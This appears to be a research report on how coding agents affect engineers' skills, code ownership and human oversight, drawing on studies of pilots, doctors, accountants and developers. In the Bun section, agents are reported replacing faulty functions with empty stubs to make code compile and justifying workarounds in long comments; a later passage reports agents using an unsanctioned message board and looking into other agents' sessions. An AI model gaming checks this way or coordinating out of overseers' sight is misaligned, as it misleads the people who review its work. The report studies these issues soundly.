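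People may also remember more if they know they'll need it. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, on handing mental work to a device. Using the device improved performance at the time but worsened results on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test and had to use the device anyway, the harm almost disappeared. This suggests that telling engineers they'll have to maintain an agent's code themselves could help. But Anthropic says the programmers learning Trio knew they would be quizzed, and those with the assistant still did worse. The programmers had also been encouraged to work as fast as possible, as many engineers are.

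Researchers have started to build coding tools that aim to help developers understand their software. Vibe-GUIDE, for instance, displays a project written by an agent as a graph of its components. Oertel and colleagues report that, in a study with 16 people, it could shift developers' understanding towards the relationships between components. That might help in a large system, where it is hard to know what else a change will affect. But a shift in what people understand isn't necessarily an overall gain, and 16 people are too few to establish whether it is.

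Balepur and colleagues propose that when a user pastes in a task description, an agent could nudge them to review the code and rewrite the request in technical terms. They also suggest training agents to write simpler code, because students whose agent produced fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their programs better. They haven't tested either idea. Shorter programs are easier to understand whoever writes them, so the link between shorter code and better understanding may have little to do with agents.

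Such tools would also have to compete with ones that people like better. After building the game, the chatbot users rated how much they would like to have various tools for a new task, on a scale from one to five. They gave the chatbot they had just used 2.7, an agent 3.9, and the option of switching between the two 4.1. One student asked what the point of learning all this was "when the AI can build it out for you". Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

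The students who said they understood their code less well did score lower, so many seem to have knowingly accepted the trade-off. It was reasonable for a game they made for course credit and would never need again. People can choose differently when they care about the result. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they avoid using language models to write code for hobby projects or when learning something new, because they want to stay in control or to understand what they are doing. At work, whoever sets the deadline may make that choice for them.

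## Whether professional skills fade over months and years of automation

The engineer can trace a fault in the expense system because he has traced many before. If an agent traces the faults for the next five years, he may get worse at it, even on software he once knew well. Nobody has had time to test this on programmers, because coding agents spread only during 2025. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and accountants, who have worked with other kinds of automation.

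Ideally, researchers would measure people's unaided skill before the automation arrived and again some years later, and compare the change with that in colleagues who kept working without it. None of the studies of these professions did all of this, so it is often unclear whether a skill faded or something else changed.

### Pilots who could still fly by hand

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the dials and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising that something is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see this research reflected in the rules of their day. Pilots could go almost two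 years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments was six months.

Those limits concern pilots who have stopped flying. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots who were still flying. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year and had spent 73% of their career hours in aircraft with a navigation computer. They flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

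Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the steering guidance off. All of them still flew by hand reasonably well, apart from some trouble holding their speed. They did much worse at navigating without the computer, which none of them practised. Fifteen could tune the old radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate it, but only one flew the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six didn't fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum.

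The researchers also planted instrument faults and disabled the usual warnings. When the pilot's altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong. Five never compared it with the cockpit's other altimeters, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of these pilots and no comparison group that had always navigated by hand. All 16 pilots remembered considerable training in navigating by hand, so forgetting is the most likely explanation, but the study can't show how much skill they had lost or when.

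Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues infer that people who follow along while the computer works keep more of their skill. If so, engineers could stay in practice by watching the agent closely. But some pilots may be less attentive in general, and would have made more errors even without years of automation.

### Polish doctors before and after an AI tool

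*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes measurements from before the automation. It covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

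The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the roughly three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the tool in the three months after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It is unlikely to be due to chance, although the data are compatible with a true fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

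The patients may have changed, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without the tool, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The reason for referral is missing from the records of more than a third of the patients in the main comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of their looking. If they hurried because they had more patients, they could have missed adenomas without losing any skill.

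On days with the tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That was still below the old rate, though the difference could be chance. Randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials, too, may have been doing worse than usual when the tool was off, which would have made the tools look better than they were. But the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain low detection on both kinds of day.

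*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling (doctors losing skill) only in this study. The review lists time trends, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations. A later study, also observational, followed endoscopists over a longer period, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. It reported that detection did not decline and found no evidence of deskilling. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers behind the Polish study, as saying that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

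### The accountants who lost track of their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case closest to the engineer's, an accounting firm in northern Europe that it calls AccComp. The firm's accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and the national rules for reporting that loss differ between a company's accounts and its taxes. Someone has to track the difference, which can build up for years. In 2008 AccComp adopted software that did the calculations, incorporated changes in the law and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form.

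In 2015 managers dropped the software to simplify the firm's IT. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants managed them in Excel. Some months later, clients and the tax agency started asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The accountants hadn't been recording the difference between the two sets of figures, because they didn't know the old software had done it for them. AccComp had to call in the software vendor's consultants to reconstruct the missing amounts.

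Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain why nobody had noticed in seven years. The software did the work correctly whether or not the accountants understood it, so their lack of understanding caused no visible problems. When the tax agency asked about an unclear item, the software suggested a reply, and one accountant remembered copying and pasting it. Another often stopped listening in the firm's training sessions because the software already took care of the rules. As accountants paid less attention, they understood less, and doing the job by hand would have become harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

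Managers saw faster work and no errors, so they didn't worry either. They had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. They only encouraged the rest to attend outside training, and never tested them. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

The software could also show how it had arrived at its figures, but over seven years the accountants rarely looked, and nothing in their daily work made them want an explanation. This casts doubt on the idea that the engineer can rely on asking his agent for explanations.

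Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based their account on 25 interviews with 16 people and didn't test anyone's skill. Forgetting wasn't the only cause of the gap. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the details, and the firm lost more knowledge when its expert resigned. The best evidence that skill faded comes from an accountant with 15 years at the firm and extensive experience with fixed assets, who also felt unsure how to do the task once the software was gone.

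### Support workers who kept part of their gains

Working with AI can also leave people more skilled than before. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* of 5,172 customer-support workers who had an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained the most. When the assistant went down, workers who had been using it kept part of the improvement. The less experienced ones also seemed to have picked up ways of communicating that stronger colleagues used.

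When the Polish doctors and the support workers had to work without a tool they had got used to, the doctors' performance had fallen and the support workers' had improved. This may be because many of the support workers were still learning the job and could learn a lot from good suggestions. A doctor with 28 years' experience may have little to learn from a box around a polyp. The support workers' average gain could also hide a loss among the best of them.

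Tsipursky offers another explanation as a hypothesis. Someone who revises a suggested reply, sees how the customer responds and then handles the next case gets useful feedback. Engineers might learn similarly from a tool that suggests a fix and leaves them to adapt it. They would have less opportunity to learn from an agent that finds the fault, fixes it and runs the tests without them.

The study covers one kind of work at one firm, and the outages are weaker evidence than a long randomised trial would be. Still, it shows that relying on an AI tool at work doesn't always make people worse at the job when the tool is unavailable.

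### What is known about programmers

Infobip, a technology company, surveyed 96 former interns from the engineering internship it has run since 2022. According to LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026), those who interned before AI tools spread rated their technical growth at 2.50 points on average, and later interns rated theirs at 1.56. The gap was widest between the winter 2023 group, which averaged 2.89, and the summer 2025 group, which averaged 0.69. Nobody in the winter 2023 group used AI heavily, while 54% of the summer 2025 group did.

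These figures are about learning a skill for the first time, not losing one, and they're weak evidence even for that. The survey asked interns to rate their own level at the start of the internship and their level now. If growth means the difference between the two, the winter 2023 interns had two and a half more years of work in which to improve than the later interns. They also reported more growth in teamwork, 2.51 points against 1.69, as one would expect if they had simply had more time.

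Infobip also compared two interns from winter 2026 who both used AI daily and turned to it first when stuck. One, who asked follow-up questions and could explain the code, reported three points of growth. The other, who accepted the output with little review, reported none. This fits the pattern Shen and Tamkin saw in their recordings, but the comparison covers only two people.

The evidence on experienced developers is even less direct. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment in August 2025 to find out how much AI speeds programmers up. The developers, who typically had ten years' experience, proposed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Many didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for that reason, and more developers than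 before declined to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed, though METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

This shows developers' preferences but doesn't measure their abilities. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours by hand and two with AI, which is a sensible choice whatever his skill. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which describes reluctance rather than lost ability.

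METR's measurements of speed don't show whether developers' unaided skill has changed. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Ten of them returned for the later experiment and were about 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty range includes no speed-up. METR thinks AI tools probably help developers more now. But the same shift would appear if the developers had become slower without AI, a loss of unaided skill like the one Budzyń and colleagues suspect among doctors in the colonoscopy trials. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the same developers comparable tasks without AI at intervals over several years.

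### How fast skills fade, and whether practice restores them

The skills that last best seem to be those that people once practised until they no longer had to think about them, such as handling an aircraft's controls. Pilots and accountants had more trouble keeping track of a process, remembering what came next and working out why something was wrong. Little in programming resembles handling the controls, except perhaps typing and the syntax of a familiar language. An agent mostly takes over diagnosis and keeping track of a process, so the engineer's skills will probably fade sooner than a pilot's handling of the controls.

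Nobody knows how soon engineers who use agents would lose their skills. Participants in the 1971 experiment went four months without any flying, whereas an engineer with an agent still works on software every day. The accountants lost their knowledge at some point over seven years, but no one checked it during that time.

If the Polish doctors lost skill, they did so within about three months, which would be remarkably fast, especially since they kept practising. After the tool arrived, they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and in the rest they still had to steer the instrument and look at the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. That would be a lapse of attention, and it might well disappear within weeks if a centre permanently stopped using the tool.

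People can regain lost knowledge. AccComp's accountants studied the tax rules, worked through example cases and used old files to reconstruct how the software had calculated its figures. Managers made training compulsory this time. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and one said she no longer had to consult the instructions all the time. The recovery took a good deal of work and depended on old records and outside consultants who still knew the job.

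Regular practice might prevent the loss, but it has to be the right kind. About half of the pilots said their airline at least sometimes had them rehearse puzzling instrument readings, but these pilots handled the planted faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think the airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. They suggest more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, possibly on a computer-based simulator. This suggests that fixing an easy bug by hand every Friday wouldn't prepare the engineer for a strange one. He would do better to practice diagnosing unfamiliar faults, which his colleagues could plant in a copy of the expense system.

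Infobip now tells interns to try a problem themselves before asking AI, and occasionally checks whether they can solve one without it. It hasn't reported whether this works. METR's experience suggests that experienced developers would resist such a rule for half of their work, but they might accept it for an hour a month.

### From one narrow task to a whole job

Most of these systems did one narrow task. The polyp tool only marks places on a screen, the assistant for support workers only suggests replies, and AccComp's software handled one branch of accounting. An agent can read the bug report, find the cause, decide on a fix, write it and test it. So an engineer who uses one gets less practice than these people did, across a wider range of skills. If skill depends on practice in the same way for engineers, they should lose more than these people did, though no one has shown this.

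Agents make more mistakes than AccComp's software did. Engineers who often have to correct their agents get practice in diagnosis and have good reason to keep checking. They might also see kinds of faults that would never have appeared in their own code. That practice will dwindle as agents improve, which is Bainbridge's point about reliable automation.

Programmers are also under less time pressure than pilots, who made several of their errors because they lost track of a flight in progress. But the accountants could have looked up the depreciation rule at any time, and didn't because they didn't know they were missing one.

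## Who still designs and understands code and websites in practice

How much skill engineers could lose depends partly on how much of their work agents have taken over. At some companies, agents already write most of the code, but it is harder to measure who decides how that code should work.

### How much of the code agents write

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, whose research institute reported in June 2026 that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post that applied the 80% to Anthropic's engineers instead of its code. The figure also doesn't distinguish between engineers who specify a feature in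 detail before Claude writes it and those who make a brief request and accept whatever it produces.

The share doesn't show whether engineers write less code by hand. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times the engineers' total daily output in 2024, so they could be writing more code themselves than before. They could also be writing almost none, because "more than 80%" sets no upper limit. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that the share depends on whether single-use scripts are counted, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in speed.

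Agents have also taken over some of the diagnosis. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little context and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. Anthropic sells Claude and chose this example, but if such cases are common, its engineers are getting much less of the practice that the pilots and accountants turned out to need.

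Agents are less dominant in public code. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, looked at the 600 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in late August 2026 and found visible signs of an agent in 21%. The true share is probably higher, since people can use an agent without leaving such signs.

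### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and gave them a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

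AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

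The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up much of the difference with automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a colleague | 89% | 68% |
| A colleague's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A colleague's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
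| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Code review catches faults and is one of the main ways engineers learn about parts of a system they didn't write. By April 2026, about four in five pull requests went through without a written comment from a colleague. The share was already about three in five at the start, so the practice didn't begin with agents. Each reviewer now had twice as many changes to deal with, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the change carefully and agreed with it.

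Reviewers were still checking agents' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The problem seems to be the total amount of code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence from public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about eight percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI, so engineers who still write their changes by hand may also get less attention from colleagues.

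The effects on quality at the company are hard to judge. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data don't cover outages or how easy the code is to maintain, and they didn't ask whether anyone could still explain the system.

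Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. The reasons behind older code may more often be unrecorded, so an agent can't find them, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which could explain the difference too. Managers increased their output most, by about 86%. He and colleagues think this is because managers who had written little code could now contribute, which supports the view that agents let more people change software.

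### Porting Bun in 11 days

A detailed record of a single large project can show who made which decision, which averages over thousands of pull requests don't. One such project is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and includes tools for building and testing it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in the language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves when they have finished with it, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. In another language, Rust, many such mistakes stop the code from compiling.

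In May 2026 Sumner had agents translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he is describing his employer's product, though he is unusually frank about what went wrong.

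Sumner made the large decisions. He chose to translate everything to Rust at once, and he wanted a literal translation that kept Bun's architecture so that his team could still maintain it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He also designed the process, in which one agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. He tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448.

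The agents made many smaller decisions. Rust code has to make clear how long each piece of data stays in memory. Agents proposed an answer for each complicated case, other agents criticised the proposals, and Sumner read over the resulting list. He wanted to split the code into about 100 parts, but some depended on one another in circles, so agents worked out where the code involved should go. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, with up to 64 agents working at a time.

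When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed because he spent most of the 11 days watching the process and reading its output. Instead of repairing the code himself, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours.

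He couldn't have read the whole result. It added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant 64 lines a minute without sleeping. He compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. His main evidence was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. The tests are in TypeScript, so he could run them unchanged on the new version. He merged the code only after every test had passed, and confirmed that none had been skipped.

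The rewrite still introduced at least 19 faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent set a size to 64 as a placeholder, and nobody replaced it with the much larger number from the original code. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. In another, a line looked almost the same in both languages, so Sumner could have compared the two versions and seen nothing wrong. But Rust leaves that kind of line out of release builds, and some web developers' pages broke when they edited a file.

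The new version seems to work well overall. Sumner counts 128 bugs it fixes, and Anthropic has shipped it inside its coding agent since June. Willison (2026) checked his copy of the agent and found the names of 563 Rust files in it.

This is strong evidence that agents can do a huge amount of skilled work under one engineer, but much weaker evidence that they can design a system, because Sumner and his team had already designed Bun. The agents had an original to copy and a million checks for finding errors in the copy, while the finance manager who wants a new expense system has no original and no such checks.

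Most of what the team knew about the code may also still apply after the port. Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust, because he asked for a literal translation. In Naur's terms, the theory of the program would have survived even though almost every line changed. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the team. It will become less plausible as they rewrite the translation into more typical Rust, as they plan to, especially if agents do most of that work too.

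### Whether agents' code is harder to change

Code can pass every test and still be awkward to build on. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the contents of some functions in real software projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept the versions that passed the existing tests, then had an agent fix a bug, add a feature or reorganise the code, starting from either an agent's version or the original human one.

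Patel and colleagues compared how many tasks agents solved when they started from agent-written code and from human-written code, using four models and four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code. They solved more in three and the same number in one. In the worst case, the success rate fell from 45.2% with human code to about 32% with agent code. In 454 cases, only one of the two starting points led to success, and in 64% of those it was the human code.

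The difference had more to do with how the code checked its inputs and handled errors than with the usual measures of complexity and length, which explained little of it. In the expense system, for example, one version of a function might reject a claim with no currency, while another assumes euros. If no test covers a missing currency, both versions pass. An agent that later adds Swiss claims could make a change that inadvertently depends on the rejection and so works only with the first version. An engineer wouldn't see the problem from a complexity score either.

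The original code came from public projects, so the models may have seen it in training, making it easier for them to work with. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and Patel et al. ran each combination only once. They also studied agents extending the code, not people. He et al. cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers extended code others had written with AI help. People who write with AI help may correct many of the problems an agent working alone would leave in.

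*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier study by He and a different group of colleagues, followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to He and colleagues, it found a persistent trade-off between speed and quality, in which work sped up in the short term but code became more complex in the long term. This needn't contradict the controlled experiment, because a project that accumulates changes faster can become harder to follow as a whole even if each AI-written change is as easy to extend as a human one.

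None of these studies covered outages, which would be the most visible sign that a firm no longer understood its software. An outage is hard to attribute to lost understanding because an investigator has to find out both what broke and what the people on duty didn't know. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues needed 25 interviews to find out what the accountants at AccComp didn't know.

### Whether agents need readable code

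Firms have kept code readable mainly because people had to change it. If agents make most of the changes, firms have less reason to do this, unless agents need readable code too. In that case, firms would keep it readable for their agents, and engineers who had to step in would also benefit.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this with six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair did the same thing, but one was cleaner, with smaller functions, clearer structure and less duplication. Agents made one version of each pair from the other, either by cleaning up a messy codebase or by making a clean one messier. Trivedi and Schmitt gave Claude Code 33 tasks and ran each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

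The agent succeeded equally often in clean and messy code. In clean code, it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back about a third less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret going back as a sign of uncertainty about an earlier edit. They work for SonarSource and used its code analyser to define clean code, so they had a commercial reason to hope for a larger effect than they found.

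Saving 7 or 8% of tokens is a weak reason to keep code readable. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. If its costs fell in proportion to token use, clean code would save it $60 to $70 per developer a month, which wouldn't pay for many hours of tidying by hand. An agent could do the tidying more cheaply, as these agents did for three of the six codebases. A firm could also leave its code messy and have an agent clean it up when people needed to read it, though the agent couldn't recover the reasons behind the code if nobody had recorded them.

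The benefit might be larger for harder tasks. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, analysed how agents worked on a standard set of programming problems. The number of steps an agent spent reading and analysing code predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines it changed (correlations of −0.20 and −0.16). Because the difference was small, they also tested directly whether understanding code was the bottleneck, by having agents merge the logic that two pieces of code shared while keeping every difference between them. As the code got longer, agents failed more often, even though the edits stayed small.

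One cause was that agents relied too much on names. A function called "check limit" that also converts currencies could mislead an agent as easily as it could a new engineer. To that extent, people and agents need the same things from code, so firms have some reason to provide them. But readable code doesn't help a firm understand its software if nobody reads it.

### Websites and agent interfaces

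There is much less evidence about websites than about code. Vendors argue that software needs interfaces built for agents, and are starting to sell the components. Axios reports that Stripe, Mastercard and OpenAI are adding ways for agents to pay for purchases, and that the start-up Mesa has introduced a file system for agents that work on long tasks. Zapier has an advantage because it spent more than a decade breaking business software into separate actions, which agents can now trigger or combine.

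The decline of human interfaces is still a forecast, because the availability of these products doesn't show how much they are used. Axios gives no figures for orders placed by agents. Even a reliable count of agents' visits to websites wouldn't show whether human interfaces are declining, because an agent can fill in the same form as a person, and then the vendor still has to keep the form working. Better evidence would be the share of a purchasing system's orders that bypass the form, and whether the vendor now fixes faults in the form more slowly.

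However, agents have already set up shared arrangements that nobody designed for them. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. After OpenAI disclosed that agents had communicated with one another, Balepur and colleagues searched the records of their own experiment. In 11% of runs, an agent had opened directories it shared with others, and in fewer than 0.2%, it had looked up another agent's session. This made no noticeable difference to their results, but they hadn't planned for it and found it only through this search.

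### What people decide and what they approve

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 developers who use coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks. These are some of the answers:

| Task | Mainly people | Both equally | Mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Saying what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
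| Deciding what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Understanding the field or an unfamiliar codebase | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces that people can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
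| Tracing code and summarising how its parts work | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Ververs and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and nearly two-thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany. They also asked who *should* do each task, so the survey measured opinions rather than what people do at work.

The answers still show that developers want to set the purpose of a change and the standard of proof, and to make the final decision. They would hand over writing the code and most of the work of finding out how existing code behaves. About half want people to do most of the work of understanding an unfamiliar codebase, yet 70% would have the agent trace the code and summarise it. If Bainbridge was right about how people learn a system, it will be difficult for people to gain that understanding while the agent does the tracing and summarising.

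The division of work between developers and agents has also shifted. Ververs and colleagues studied what four prominent early users of coding agents wrote in 2025. All four decided for themselves how to split up the work and what information to give the agent. A year later, the surveyed developers on average treated both as tasks to share with the agent. Splitting up the work is a design decision because it largely determines which parts an engineer can check separately.

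Final judgement is less secure in practice than in the survey. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 32% of pull requests had no review by a colleague in April 2026, and the company had begun to let automated reviewers approve some changes. The developers who submitted those changes may still have read them closely. But even if a firm requires a person to approve each change, that person has not made the decision if they accept the agent's proposal only because the tests pass, without considering what else the code could do.

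By this standard, Sumner decided on Rust, the literal translation and the evidence he would accept. He read the agents' answers about how long data should stay in memory and was well able to judge them, but he mostly ratified them. He neither decided nor ratified the limit for file names, because he didn't know there was anything to approve. The same could easily happen with the €60 rule. If the agent doesn't ask whether the tip counts, an employee may be the first to find out how the code treats it, when a €58 dinner is held for a second approver.

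Sumner knew which questions to ask because he had written the first version of Bun himself. An engineer who joins his team next year could have the same authority over the code but know much less about what to look for.

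## Whether people can oversee agents they understand less well

Many firms and legislators let AI systems act on condition that a person supervises them. A firm can give a new engineer a stop button on his first day, but to use it well, he has to be watching when the agent does something wrong, know the system well enough to recognise the mistake, and have the time and authority to act.

### What the law asks of an overseer

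Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out how people should supervise "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

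These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as job screening, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. An agent that files expense claims or edits a firm's code probably isn't high-risk, so the firm will mostly decide for itself how to supervise it.

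The duty concerning automation bias looks weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A provider can easily add an on-screen warning, but the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed found that instructions didn't prevent automation bias. An approver who knows about the bias may still have too many requests to review each one carefully.

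Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues more broadly that policies requiring human oversight assume abilities people don't have. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful", but together they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it.

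Green found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, they often do so to jail people the algorithm would have released, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. So people who can override a system can make its decisions worse. Explaining a system's recommendations doesn't reliably help, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

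Like Bainbridge, Green points out that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

He also worries that a human overseer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it. An engineer who approves an agent's change could likewise take the blame if the change fails, even though someone else chose the agent and set the deadline.

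Green's evidence doesn't fully apply to agents. A judge can't check whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas an engineer can run the code and an approver can open the receipt. One of the algorithms Green discusses is also an exception, because child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. People may therefore supervise agents better than risk scores, at least when they have time to check.

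### How supervision could wear itself out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents gets harder the longer people do it, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so it relies on other people's evidence, which is much better for some steps of the argument than for others.

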